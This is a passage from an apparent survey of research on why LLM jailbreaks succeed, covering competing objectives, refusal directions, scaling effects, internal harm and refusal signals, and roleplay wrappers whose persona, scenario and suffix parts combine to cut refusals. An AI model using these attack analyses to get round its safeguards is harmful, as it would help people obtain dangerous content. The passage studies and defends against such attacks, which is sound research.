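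Measuring harm recognition and the refusal signal separately doesn't always distinguish the two failure modes. If a model doesn't recognize the harm, that would suggest mismatched generalization, but if it does and complies anyway, either failure mode could be the cause. Chua and colleagues measured both signals for successful attacks that used personas, rewording and disguise as program code, and they report that such attacks separate harm recognition from refusal. Wei and colleagues' scheme would put personas under competing objectives and code under mismatched generalization, so a gap between the signals doesn't show which category an attack belongs to. A model might recognize harm in program code without having learned to refuse it there, which would still be a failure of generalization.

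### Are the labels assigned after the fact?

A critic can say that the two terms only redescribe successful attacks. If a disguised request works, safety training must not have generalized to it, and if a plainly worded one works, another objective must have outweighed safety. Later authors do apply the terms inconsistently. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) classifies automated searches for a successful prompt as competing objectives. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) applies that term to prompts that ask the model to begin its response agreeably or that suppress refusals, and mentions automated searches only as newer attacks.

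Wei and colleagues did more than label attacks after the fact. They used the two ideas to design new attacks, which outperformed most existing ones, and their controls changed the element that was supposed to matter while leaving the rest of the prompt much the same. Still, an attack can work for a reason its designer did not have in mind, and they acknowledge that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly. A stricter test would be to predict the remedy in advance. If an encoded request succeeds through mismatched generalization, then adding encoded requests to safety training should stop it, and should help less against attacks that rely on competing objectives.

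Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, try to make the labels less arbitrary by tying them to regions of the training data. The largest region is everything the model saw in pretraining. It contains two smaller regions that overlap, the helpful and the harmful answers in the preference data. Competing objectives occur in the overlap, where an answer is both helpful and harmful. Mismatched generalization occurs in the part of the pretraining region that the preference data does not reach. They add a third weakness, lack of robustness, for parts of the harmful region with too few training examples, where small changes to a prompt can defeat the safeguard. They classify automated prompt searches under this third weakness, and attacks that draw on several weaknesses as mixed.

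The domain-based account draws the boundary between the two categories differently from Wei and colleagues, who count the pull of fluent continuation as a competing objective. In the domain-based account, only helpfulness and harmlessness compete. An attack that uses a prefill, in which someone else writes the first words of the model's answer, therefore counts as mismatched generalization, because safety training covered the request but not an answer that has already begun to comply. Both descriptions are reasonable. Wei and colleagues' description suggests changing how training weighs its goals, while the domain-based one suggests adding examples of answers that start badly. The regions are hard to use in practice because outsiders cannot inspect the preference data of commercial models, and the difference between too few examples and none is one of degree.

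*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) tests mismatched generalization directly. If safety training covers familiar attacks only one at a time, combinations of them should get through. On OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, with 70 harmful prompts in seven categories, the attack success rate rose from 14.3% for a single technique to 71.4% for a combination.

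The result fits the hypothesis but supports it only weakly. The study reports a measured rate for only one of its three techniques used alone, so it does not establish that each fails by itself. The two percentages equal exactly one and five categories out of seven, which makes the comparison coarser than 70 prompts would suggest. Shida and colleagues also explain the effect as overload, in which the added tasks leave the model less capacity for judging safety. This different mechanism could operate even if safety training had covered every combination. Replacing the extra techniques with harmless tasks of equal difficulty would help separate the two explanations.

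### Refusal-escape directions

In *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) argue more mathematically that vulnerabilities will remain. They represent each token in a prompt as a list of numbers, so that the whole prompt is a point in a continuous space and a jailbreak is a path from a refused prompt to an answered one. A refusal-escape direction is a small step that moves the model from refusing towards answering without changing its assessment of the harm.

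Suppose a prompt consists of two numbers, and the model reads harm from the first alone, while its tendency to answer depends on both, with sensitivities (2, 1). Removing the part that also affects the reading of harm leaves (0, 1). A step along the second number then makes an answer more likely, although the model reads the request as just as harmful as before. In general,

R = P(Jᵀy)

where y is the direction in the model's final state that separates answering from refusing, Jᵀ translates it into a direction in the input, and P removes whatever would change the reading of harm. If refusal depended only on recognized harm, R would be zero.

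Chen and colleagues prove that R is an exact sum of contributions from attention, MLPs, normalization (which rescales the states), and the additions in the residual stream, plus a final term. This term is the part of the answer-or-refuse direction that lies outside the reading of harm at the end of the network. Some of these contributions vanish only under special conditions, so the attention and MLP layers have to cancel them while also producing good answers to harmless requests.

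The main theorem shows that these two requirements can be incompatible. It assumes that the relevant functions are analytic, so their values on any small region determine their values throughout a connected region containing it. Exact cancellation near harmful prompts therefore also determines what the layers do near harmless prompts. If good answers to harmless prompts require different behavior, no setting of the weights can meet both requirements, and safety has to be traded against usefulness.

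The theorem depends heavily on the word "exact." By the same reasoning, no network could follow one smooth formula exactly for one kind of input and a different formula for another, yet networks routinely approximate such mixtures. Chen and colleagues grant that shrinking the escape directions below some threshold may be enough in practice, and they do not prove that the two demands differ in every real model. The theorem rules out a perfect solution under its assumptions but sets no lower limit on how rare or weak the remaining openings could be.

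They examined five open models and five existing attacks, with 100 pairs of a refused prompt and a successful jailbreak for each combination of model and attack. Along the path from the refused prompt to the jailbreak, the escape direction accounted for nearly all of the local shift towards answering, and the final term contributed most consistently. They suggest this helps explain attacks that exploit competing objectives, which steer the model by something other than the harmful request.

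This result is partly due to how it was measured. Chen and colleagues represent the reading of harm by one fixed direction, which they take from the model's sensitivity at the original prompt. Removing one direction from a space with many thousands of dimensions usually leaves most of a change intact, so a share close to 100% is not surprising. They did not compare successful jailbreaks with failed ones or with harmless rewordings, and they did not test whether suppressing the escape directions prevents jailbreaks. They name both the comparisons and the test as future work.

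### Will more scale help?

Wei and colleagues argue that scale alone will solve neither problem. Competing objectives come from what training rewards, which does not change with model size. Mismatched generalization may get worse, because a larger model can understand more kinds of input that safety training has to cover. The Base64 attack succeeded on 34% of requests to GPT-4 but 3% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly failed to understand the encoded text. The role-play prompt, however, succeeded more often on GPT-3.5 Turbo (97%) than on GPT-4 (75%). The models also differed in their safety training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

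*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie et al., 2024) comes closer to isolating the effect of model size by comparing models of different sizes within two families. Without safety training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. In one spam-detection task, an attack worked better on the larger of two models, which had over 50 times as many parameters. Among Qwen2.5 chat models, which had received safety training, robustness rose steadily with size. Larger models also learned more from each example in adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks against it, though they needed more computation for the same gain. So size seems to make safety training more effective without replacing it.

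*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against the unqualified claim that scale won't help. Panfilov and colleagues had language models attack each other in more than 600 pairings. Attacks succeeded far less often once the target scored higher than the attacker on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They infer that attackers of fixed ability, including people, will become less effective as models improve. Four early Llama models were much more robust than their ability predicted, which they attribute to heavy safety tuning. Attackers can also switch to better models as these appear, so the gap in ability between attacker and target need not grow.

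The pattern is weaker with human attackers. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models' capability with their resistance to attacks in a public competition and finds that capability accounts for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Xander Davies describes the more capable models as only "a bit better". AISI had found universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, in every system it had tested, but the expert time needed to find one rose from 10 minutes to over seven hours between two systems released six months apart. AISI attributes such differences mostly to how much effort developers put into safeguards.

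Smaller comparisons are also inconclusive. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) finds that larger models had lower attack success rates in a comparison of seven, but the correlation of −0.64 could be due to chance (p = 0.12). *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that the middle-sized of three reward models was generally the most robust. The claim holds if "alone" is taken literally, because size gives no dependable protection without safety training, though it often helps when combined with it.

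Wei and colleagues also conclude that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle they call safety-capability parity. A filter that cannot read Base64 will miss a harmful request written in it, even though the model can read the request. AISI gives the same warning about monitoring models that are weaker than the system they monitor. Parity addresses mismatched generalization better than competing objectives, because a model can recognize a harmful request and still comply. Parity is also not always necessary. A simple filter could reject everything it cannot read, but this would cause over-refusal for people who write in a rare language or have an innocent reason to encode their text.

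## Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse: two internal signals

Some jailbreaks separate harm recognition from refusal. Both are easier to see first in a request that involves no attack. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. The model refused, although it will advertise either product by itself. Mixing the two produces a toxic gas, but no single word in the request is alarming, so the model has to infer the danger from what it has learned about the combination.

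### From a known danger to a refusal

The attribution graph for "I", the first word of the refusal, starts from features for separate words, such as "bleach" and "ammonia". It also contains features for the dangers of mixing household cleaners, and for a person asking and an assistant replying. A chain of three clusters with fuzzy boundaries leads to the refusal: one for a harmful request from a human, one for the assistant refusing, and one that promotes "I" as the opening of a refusal. Features for warning the user stay weak because the assistant and refusal features inhibit them. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the model was trained so strongly to give its stock apology that this displaced a sensible warning.

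They tested this account by suppressing one group of features at a time:

- Without the features for the danger of mixing, the refusal chain and the warning features both weakened, and the model complied. It still added a warning eventually, because the researchers had not suppressed anything on the words "bleach" and "ammonia" in its own answer.
- Without the harmful-request features, the model did not refuse immediately. It still had the specific knowledge of the danger, and it wrote something closer to a public safety notice than an advertisement.
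- Without the features for a human talking to an assistant, it opened with a warning instead of a refusal.

The second result matters most here because the model's knowledge of the danger still shaped its answer after the researchers had disabled the step that normally turns that knowledge into a refusal.

Lindsey and colleagues estimated how features affect each other across many texts, not just one prompt. They found features for assassination, criminals and blackmail upstream of a general harmful-request feature. These upstream features respond to their subjects in ordinary text as well as in chats. The harmful-request features respond to many kinds of harm, typically when a person asks an assistant for something inappropriate, and they feed into refusal features deeper in the model. These connections fit the researchers' hypothesis that fine-tuning combines the separate kinds of harm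 learned in pretraining into general harmful-request features.

Part of their evidence is that sets of features learned from pretraining text alone included very few for refusal. This is at most suggestive, because such text contains few examples of assistants declining requests, so the method was unlikely to find refusal features even if the model had them. The multiple-choice experiment by Goel and colleagues gives better support. A statement of harmful intent roughly halved Haiku's accuracy, but the base model, which had only been through pretraining, still answered every question correctly. Later training therefore seems to have connected harm to withholding help, though Goel and colleagues leave open whether it built a new mechanism or extended an old one.

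### From one refusal direction to many features

In 2024 the refusal signal looked much simpler. For each of 13 models, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, Arditi and colleagues computed a difference of means at every layer and every formatting token after the request. They kept the direction that best stopped refusals when removed and best caused them when added, with little effect on other behaviour. Removing this direction sharply reduced refusals on 100 harmful requests, and adding it produced refusals on 100 harmless ones.

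One direction was thus enough to control refusal, but the procedure was designed to select only one, so it could not rule out others. It also did not establish what the direction represents. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga and explained that yoga can be dangerous. The model may have come to represent yoga as harmful, or it may have begun to refuse and then produced a reason that fit, much as Haiku did when it misdescribed a question about detecting bombs.

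Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, replaced the averages with an optimization that searches directly for directions that control refusal. On open models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole cones of them. A cone contains every direction of the form

r = α₁b₁ + α₂b₂ + … + αₖbₖ, with no α below zero

where b₁ to bₖ are basis directions. With two of these, the cone is the wedge between two arrows, and any arrow inside the wedge also controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues also showed that perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent, because removing one can change how later layers use the other. They therefore searched for directions that stay independent under such interventions, and found several. Lindsey and colleagues consider their own results consistent with a cone, since the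 several dozen features that most influenced Haiku's refusals on 200 harmful prompts fall loosely into a number of groups by meaning.

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, used sparse autoencoders to break the signal down further in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they looked for a set of features whose removal would end the refusal. They succeeded on 33% of the prompts with Gemma and 70% with Llama. When they removed the same number of randomly chosen active features, Llama complied with none of the prompts and Gemma with five, so the effect depends on which features are removed, not only on how many.

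Many features in these sets were inactive on the prompts where they seemed to matter. When the researchers removed only the active features, the number of successes fell from roughly 600 to 372 on Llama and from roughly 280 to 103 on Gemma. They attribute this to redundancy, where removing some features causes inactive ones to turn on and maintain the refusal.

It is less clear that these backup features recognize harm. On Llama, 74% of them became active on system tokens once the other features were removed, nearly all of them on the marker that opens the text. This marker comes before the request, and attention heads cannot read later tokens, so the activity there must be a response to the removal rather than to what the user asked. The marker's state can still affect everything that follows. Prakash and colleagues strengthened backup features there on harmless prompts. Gemma then described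 meditation as harmful and, at higher strengths, refused to discuss it, while Llama produced broken text with stray uses of "no".

The feature lists call for caution because most of the features are labeled as relating to punctuation or programming, not harm. Prakash and colleagues also cite a finding that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts share only about 30% of their features.

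### Two positions in the prompt

These three studies all began with harmful prompts that the models refused, and such prompts cannot separate a signal for harm from one for refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, all plainly worded and without jailbreaks.

Zhao and colleagues recorded the model's state at the last token of the user's request and at the last formatting token before the answer. The model can draw on the whole request at both positions. They chose these positions because models refused far fewer harmful requests when the formatting tokens were missing, which suggests that refusal often forms at those tokens.

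At each position, the states for refused harmful requests and for answered harmless requests formed two clusters. The researchers then checked which cluster the exceptions were closer to, meaning harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the request, the exceptions grouped by whether the request was harmful, so a harmful request that the model answered lay near the refused harmful ones. At the last formatting token, they grouped by whether the model answered, so the same request lay near the answered harmless ones. The researchers did not find the grouping by harm at any of the neighbouring positions they checked.

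The difference between the cluster averages at the end of the request gives a harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues found that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1 in Llama 2, where 1 means that two directions are the same and 0 means that they are perpendicular. Yet steering along either direction made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, as expected if recognizing harm normally leads to refusal. Researchers therefore cannot distinguish the two directions by counting refusals.

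### The reply-inversion task

Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which the model signals that it recognizes harm by agreeing. They showed it a user's request and asked whether the request could cause harm, with instructions to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise.

| What the user wants | No steering | Steering along the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
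| To make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| To make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction reversed) | "No" |

Adding the harmfulness direction makes a model refuse an ordinary request but say "Certainly" in this task. A direction that promoted only refusal words or only agreement words could not have both effects. The refusal direction makes "No" more likely in both rows, even where "No" is wrong.

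The two directions clearly have different effects. Zhao and colleagues also conclude that steering along the refusal direction generally leaves the model's judgment of harm unchanged, but the task is weaker evidence for this. In the cake example, "No" is both the correct answer and the word that the refusal direction promotes, so the model's judgment could change without changing its reply.

A reader of the researchers' online summary objected that a model that says "No" has answered the question, whereas a real refusal would decline to answer it. One of the researchers replied that "refusal" is mainly a functional name for the direction, which draws out whatever refusing words suit the context. The researcher expected that a model not told to choose between two words would sometimes decline and sometimes answer with something like "No". On this view, the refusal signal is shallow, in that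 it promotes the wording of a refusal and need not represent a decision to withhold help.

### How closely the two directions align

Chua and colleagues measured how the alignment changes with depth and extended the comparison from the prompt to the answer. On the prompt side they used the same two positions as Zhao and colleagues. For the response side they averaged the model's states over the first 32 tokens of its answers and defined

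harm = harmful answers − harmless answers
refusal = refusals − harmful answers

with each term standing for an average state. To get harmful answers from models that normally refuse, they removed the refusal direction. This gives four directions in all, two for the prompt and two for the answer.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the prompt-side directions for harm and refusal are most similar around layer 12 of 32 and least similar between layers 20 and 28. The cosine similarity between the response-side directions also falls, from 0.45 at layer 12 to 0.27 at layer 27. At layer 27, the prompt-side and response-side directions for each concept are still aligned, while harm and refusal are close to perpendicular.

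Qwen2.5-7B is different. The cosine between its prompt-side harm and refusal directions is only 0.05 to 0.17 through most of the network, but the cosine between its response-side directions rises from 0.42 at layer 12 to 0.69 at layer 27, an angle of about 46 degrees. Its harm and refusal signals therefore overlap a great deal while it writes. The prompt-side and response-side versions of each concept are only loosely related, with cosines of about 0.3 at layer 27.

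Chua and colleagues added Mistral, Phi-3 and Gemma 2 models. They report that the response-side separation holds in all five families, while the prompt-side separation is clear in Llama and Gemma but weaker in Mistral and Qwen. The Qwen results are hard to reconcile with their layer-by-layer figures, which show the prompt-side pair far apart and the response-side pair close together.

The dependence on depth is a serious objection to speaking of two signals without qualification. A researcher who measured Llama only at layer 12 would find all four directions near a single axis and could reasonably report one signal. Chua and colleagues choose their layers with a score:

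score = (1 − |cos(harm, refusal)| on the prompt side) × (the same on the response side) × |cos(harm on the two sides)| × |cos(refusal on the two sides)|

The score is high only at layers where harm and refusal are far apart and each concept keeps the same direction from prompt to answer. This is a sensible way to choose where to intervene, but the values at layers chosen this way overstate how separate the two concepts are across the whole network.

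The two-signal account requires the signals to be separate only at some point between reading the request and choosing the first word. A model could form one general judgment in its middle layers and later divide it into "this is harmful" and "decline", and an input could then still change one without the other. Low cosines alone do not establish this separation, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama 3.1 8B's states, are usually almost perpendicular, with a typical absolute cosine of about 0.016. Wollschläger and colleagues also showed that perpendicular directions can still affect each other. The stronger evidence comes from requests on which the two signals differ and from steering them separately.

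### A harmless request that sounds dangerous, and a harmful one in mild words

A model may refuse when someone asks how to kill a frozen computer program. The clusters that Zhao and colleagues found suggest one explanation, which is that the model represents the request as harmless by its last word but still forms a refusal over the formatting tokens that follow. Over-refusal would then be a fault in the link between the two signals, not in the recognition of harm.

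However, harm recognition can itself be too broad. Chen and Lindsey measured the activity of one of Haiku's harmful-request features on short prompts, as a share of its highest level among the displayed examples. It reached 78.8% on a direct request for bomb-making instructions and 78.2% on a plain question about what a notorious book on explosives contains. The feature apparently responds to the association with weapons as much as to any harmful purpose. If the model refused a librarian's question about the book, improving the connection between harm recognition and refusal would not help, because the harm signal is already active.

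Mild wording can cause the opposite error. Chua and colleagues tested harmful requests that an automated method had reworded to resemble educational or safety-minded questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, these requests scored lower than ordinary harmless prompts on the harmfulness direction in almost every layer. The refusal direction was still active on them at layer 27, so it can be active without a high harmfulness score. The paper describes Qwen's harmfulness scores inconsistently, as below zero in one place and moderate to high in another.

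Models can still detect harm in mildly worded requests. The wording of the bleach and ammonia request is entirely mild, but Haiku detected the danger using knowledge about the ingredients. Zhao and colleagues classified requests by their position relative to the harm clusters, which correctly flagged 75% of successful persuasion-based jailbreaks on Qwen2.

### Do the probes read harm or something that accompanies it?

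On some requests the harm signal is strong and the refusal signal is weak, while on others the reverse is true. Steering each signal also changes the model's answers differently, so the two cannot be the same signal. One could still doubt, however, that the harm signal represents harm itself.

Chua and colleagues took their harmful prompts from AdvBench, which contains blunt one-sentence demands, and their harmless ones from UltraChat, which contains chat conversations. The resulting direction could therefore partly reflect bluntness. If so, a politely reworded harmful request would score low even if the model recognized the harm. Using pairs of prompts that differ only in the harmful detail would reduce this risk.

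Their response-side harm directions may measure more than harm. The cosine between harm and refusal is positive in both Llama and Qwen, which, given how the directions are defined, means that the average refusal scores higher on the harm direction than the average harmful answer does. Refusals often name the harm they decline to assist, which may fully explain the result, but the direction could also reflect a grave or disapproving tone.

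The reply-inversion task is the best answer to the critic, because adding mere bluntness to the model's state probably wouldn't make it output that baking a cake could cause harm. Zhao and colleagues also report that models retrained to accept harmful requests keep their harm recognition almost unchanged. This shows that behaviour can change while the signal stays the same, but not whether the signal tracks harm or wording, since retraining would have had no reason to alter either.

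Work on Claude 3.5 Haiku also supports the separation, using individual features instead of averages over two sets of prompts. The refusal feature from the multiple-choice experiment is active when the assistant detects harm and offers an alternative. Weakening it restored nearly all the correct answers, but weakening the harm-detection feature on the correct answer did not restore them consistently. Goel and colleagues suggest that harm recognition may be spread over more features and layers than refusal. Refusal can also have causes other than a harmful request. For example, the refusal feature interacts negatively with a feature for users listing medical symptoms, a situation in which the model usually declines to diagnose and recommends a doctor.

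Zhao and colleagues found a similar imbalance in open models, where harmfulness directions vary more across categories of risk than refusal directions do. This fits Anthropic's account, in which many concepts of harm contribute to a more general tendency to refuse. A single harmfulness direction is therefore an average over the categories in the examples used to compute it, and may miss kinds of harm that those examples don't include.

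## How jailbreak prompts weaken these signals before the answer begins

A jailbreak prompt can weaken harm recognition, the refusal signal or both while the model is still processing the prompt. A prefill instead leaves the request unchanged and alters only how the answer opens. Chua and colleagues measured this weakening in Llama 3.1 8B, using successful prompts from three kinds of attack. They scored each prompt on the prompt-side harmfulness and refusal directions at layer 27, where the two are close to perpendicular. The scores place each prompt on a plane, with harm on one axis and refusal on the other. Plainly worded harmful requests score high on both axes, while harmless requests score high on neither.

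The attacks ended up in different parts of the plane:

- Persona prompts, which tell the model to play a character without the usual restrictions, still scored high for harm but low for refusal.
- Rewritten requests came from PAIR, a method in which one language model rewords a refused request until the target model answers it. They scored very low for harm, yet the refusal direction stayed active.
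- Requests disguised as program code scored low for both and lay close to harmless prompts.

The model complied with the rewritten requests even though the refusal direction was active, which does not fit Chua and colleagues' general explanation that successful attacks suppress this direction while the model reads the prompt. Perhaps refusal also depends on harm recognition, or perhaps one direction at one layer captures only part of the refusal signal. The plane also contains only successful attacks. If failed persona prompts lay in the same place as successful ones, their position would describe this kind of prompt without explaining why it works. Testing this requires comparing successful and failed prompts, then changing the model's internal states to see whether refusal returns.

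### Persona, scenario and suffix

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) did both for roleplay prompts. They used 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, another standard collection. For each request, they wrote a harmless counterpart by hand, keeping the topic, grammatical form and kind of output requested but removing the harmful goal. Chua and colleagues computed their directions without this control.

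The researchers put both versions of each request into four wrappers, which are texts that surround a request with a role, a setting and instructions. The settings were academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a red-team exercise and historical case analysis. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B. Without a wrapper, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and the collection. With a wrapper, the refusal rate fell to between 0% and 10.4%, averaged over the four wrappers. Qwen3 gave harmful help on 97.4% of the wrapped AdvBench requests when it answered directly, and still did so on 91.6% even when it could reason in writing first.

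To find out which part of a wrapper matters, Chowdhury and colleagues divided each one into three: a persona before the request, a scenario framing the request, and a suffix of task, rules and output instructions after it. They then tested all eight combinations on 457 request pairs, leaving the request itself unchanged. These are the averages for the first three models:

| Parts present | Harmful help | Refusal |
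|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Suffix | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and suffix | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and suffix | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

The remaining answers were neither refusals nor harmful help, so two combinations with almost the same refusal rate can differ by 15 points in their rate of harmful help.

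No part has much effect by itself. The scenario alone raises the rate of harmful help by 5.4 points, and the suffix alone raises it by 12.5. If these effects simply added up, using both would give a rate of 31.8%, but the measured rate is 65.8%. The persona adds 3.7 points to a bare request but 31.2 points when the scenario is already present, so testing it only on a bare request would make it seem unimportant.

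With Qwen3 included, the extra effect of combining scenario and suffix is 35.0 points without a persona and −9.2 points with one. A persona therefore seems to produce some of the effect that the scenario and suffix would otherwise produce together. This result depends on labels from automated judges, which marked 9,302 of 58,496 answers as uncertain. If every uncertain or unclassified answer were mislabelled in the least favourable way, the extra effect could disappear or change sign. Even then, the scenario and the suffix would each still increase harmful help when the other is present.

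### Safety-relay attenuation

Chowdhury and colleagues next examined how the complete wrappers affect the model's internal states. They averaged these states over the tokens of the request, and separately over the formatting tokens that introduce the answer. At each place, they subtracted the average for the harmless versions from the average for the harmful ones. This contrast shows how differently the model represents the two kinds of request at that point.

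Let r be the contrast for plain requests, which serves as the reference, and δ the contrast for the same requests inside a wrapper. The projection score is

ρ = (δ · r) / (r · r)

apart from a tiny constant in the denominator that prevents division by zero. A score of 1 means that the wrapped contrast is as strong along the reference as the plain one, and a score of 0 means that nothing is left along it.

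Suppose the reference is (4, 0) at both places. If the wrapped contrast is (3.6, 1) at the request, the score there is (3.6 × 4 + 1 × 0) / 16 = 0.9. If it is (1, 2) at the start of the answer, the score there is 4 / 16 = 0.25. The distinction between harmful and harmless is almost intact when the model reads the request but mostly gone when it is about to answer.

The real scores follow this pattern. The table gives averages over the last quarter of the layers on AdvBench, for requests that the model refused when they were plain:

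| Model | At the request, refusal lost | At the answer's start, refusal lost | At the answer's start, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 | 0.07 | no such requests |

The researchers propose that the difference between harmful and harmless requests influences refusal through a link they call the "safety relay". They call the drop between the two places "safety-relay attenuation". The pattern was the same on HarmBench, with somewhat higher scores.

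A score can fall because the contrast shrinks or because it turns away from the reference. In the example, (1, 2) has a length of about 2.24, which is 56% of the reference's length, and its cosine with the reference is 0.45. Multiplying 0.56 by 0.45 gives the same score of 0.25. On AdvBench, the contrast at the start of the answer shrank to between 17% and 29% of its length on plain requests across the four models, and its cosine with the reference was between 0.29 and 0.53. Shrinking more consistently distinguishes requests the models stopped refusing from those they still refused.

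The drop between the two places is easy to overinterpret. Attention heads cannot read later tokens, so a suffix placed after the request cannot change the model's states at the request. Part of what looks like preserved harm recognition therefore follows from the architecture. The Llama and Qwen models also received a short system message with the plain requests but not with the wrapped ones. Gemma received no system message in either case and shows the same drop, so the missing message cannot be the whole explanation.

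Comparing the last two columns is more informative because both groups of requests had a wrapper. The contrast at the answer's start was two to three times as strong when the model still refused as when it did not. For some wrappers the model kept refusing only a handful of requests, four in one case, but the gap remained when the researchers left out wrappers with fewer than 20 such requests. The request-side score hardly depended on whether the model refused. When it did, the score was 0.83, 0.74 and 0.74 in the first three models. So how strongly a model recognizes harm at the request does not predict whether a roleplay prompt will work, at least by this measure. Models also refused when the contrast at the answer's start was around 0.3, so losing most of that contrast does not by itself end refusal.

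### Restoring the contrast

To test for cause, Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing difference back. During a wrapped harmful request, they changed the states at the answer's start in one layer by

α(r − δ)

where α sets the strength. In the example, r − δ is (4, 0) − (1, 2) = (3, −2), and adding it once turns the contrast of (1, 2) back into (4, 0).

With the best layer and strength for each wrapper, Llama refused 100% of the requests it had stopped refusing because of the wrapper. This held for all four wrappers on both AdvBench and HarmBench. Gemma refused between 92.3% and 100% on AdvBench and between 75.7% and 94.4% on HarmBench. On AdvBench, Qwen2.5 refused at least 99.5% with three of the wrappers and 71.1% with the academic one. Qwen3 varied the most. Its refusal rate on AdvBench rose by 100 percentage points with the historical wrapper, 99.2 with the red-team wrapper and 0.2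 with the military one.

The reverse edit removed the state's component along the reference while the model processed plain harmful requests. This prevented up to 96.8% of refusals in Qwen2.5, but lowered Qwen3's refusal rate by at most 33.7 percentage points.

These figures show that the states at the answer's start can control refusal. They are poor estimates of how well a repair would work on new requests, because the researchers computed the direction, chose the settings and measured the effect on the same requests. The best settings also used strengths of 1.5 to 3, which go beyond literal repair. At a strength of 2, the example's contrast becomes (7, −2) and its score 1.75, far above what a plain harmful request produces. Such an edit may simply force the model to refuse, much as adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse to discuss yoga.

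A second set of edits used settings fixed in advance and 258 other request pairs, although most of those pairs had appeared in earlier analyses. The researchers moved the model's internal states at the start of the answer towards their average for prompts without one part of the wrapper. When the suffix was present and there was no persona, undoing the scenario's effect reduced harmful help by 13.2 to 71.7 points, depending on the model. It also increased refusal of the harmless counterparts, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. The edit therefore restores refusal but not the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

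### Attention heads that carry the scenario

In Llama, Chowdhury and colleagues traced part of the effect to individual components. They replaced the outputs of three attention heads in one layer with the outputs those heads produce on the same request without the scenario. Harmful help fell by 56.2 points (95% interval 49.6 to 62.6), while replacing the outputs of random groups of heads did not have this effect. For the suffix, the largest reduction was 33.3 points and came from an MLP.

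Inserting the outputs in the other direction had a much weaker effect. When the prompt lacked the scenario, giving the three heads the outputs they produce with it raised harmful help by only 20.5 points. The heads therefore matter more for keeping the jailbreak working than for creating it. The researchers also tested what the heads respond to and which later components depend on them, but neither test gave a clear answer.

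The result fits what Arditi and colleagues found for a different attack, which appends a string found by automated search to the request. According to Chowdhury and colleagues' summary of that work, the string suppresses the refusal direction and redirects attention in the heads that contribute to that direction. If those heads attend to the string instead of the harmful words, the harm signal can remain in the states at the request without reaching the point where the answer begins. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, cite Hu, Chen and Ho for the broader claim that attention shifts away from the harmful request as an attack proceeds. The roleplay study did not measure what its heads attended to, so it cannot confirm that roleplay works this way.

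### The case for a shared mechanism

Persona prompts, rewritten requests and code disguises leave different traces at the end of the prompt. They could still share an important step, in which case one countermeasure might work against all of them.

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested this with jailbreak vectors, each the average difference between a model's states on requests with one type of jailbreak and on the same requests without it. As expected, subtracting a vector while the model handled a jailbreak of the same type weakened the attack. It also reduced the success of other types that had little in common with it in meaning. Ball and colleagues suggest that the common mechanism is suppressed harm recognition, since effective jailbreaks noticeably lowered the model's perception of harm.

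The transfer is good evidence that different attacks affect something in common, because it comes from an intervention, but what they share is less certain. Every jailbreak vector comes from comparing requests the model tends to answer with requests it tends to refuse, so each vector probably includes a loss of the refusal signal. Subtracting the vector would then push the model towards refusal, even if different attacks had weakened that signal in different ways.

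It is also doubtful that all jailbreaks work by suppressing harm recognition. In the 2024 version of their paper, Ball and colleagues found no consistent relationship between how much a type of jailbreak lowered the harm signal and how often it succeeded. The persona prompts that Chua and colleagues measured kept a high harm score, and the roleplay wrappers preserved most of the contrast at the request.

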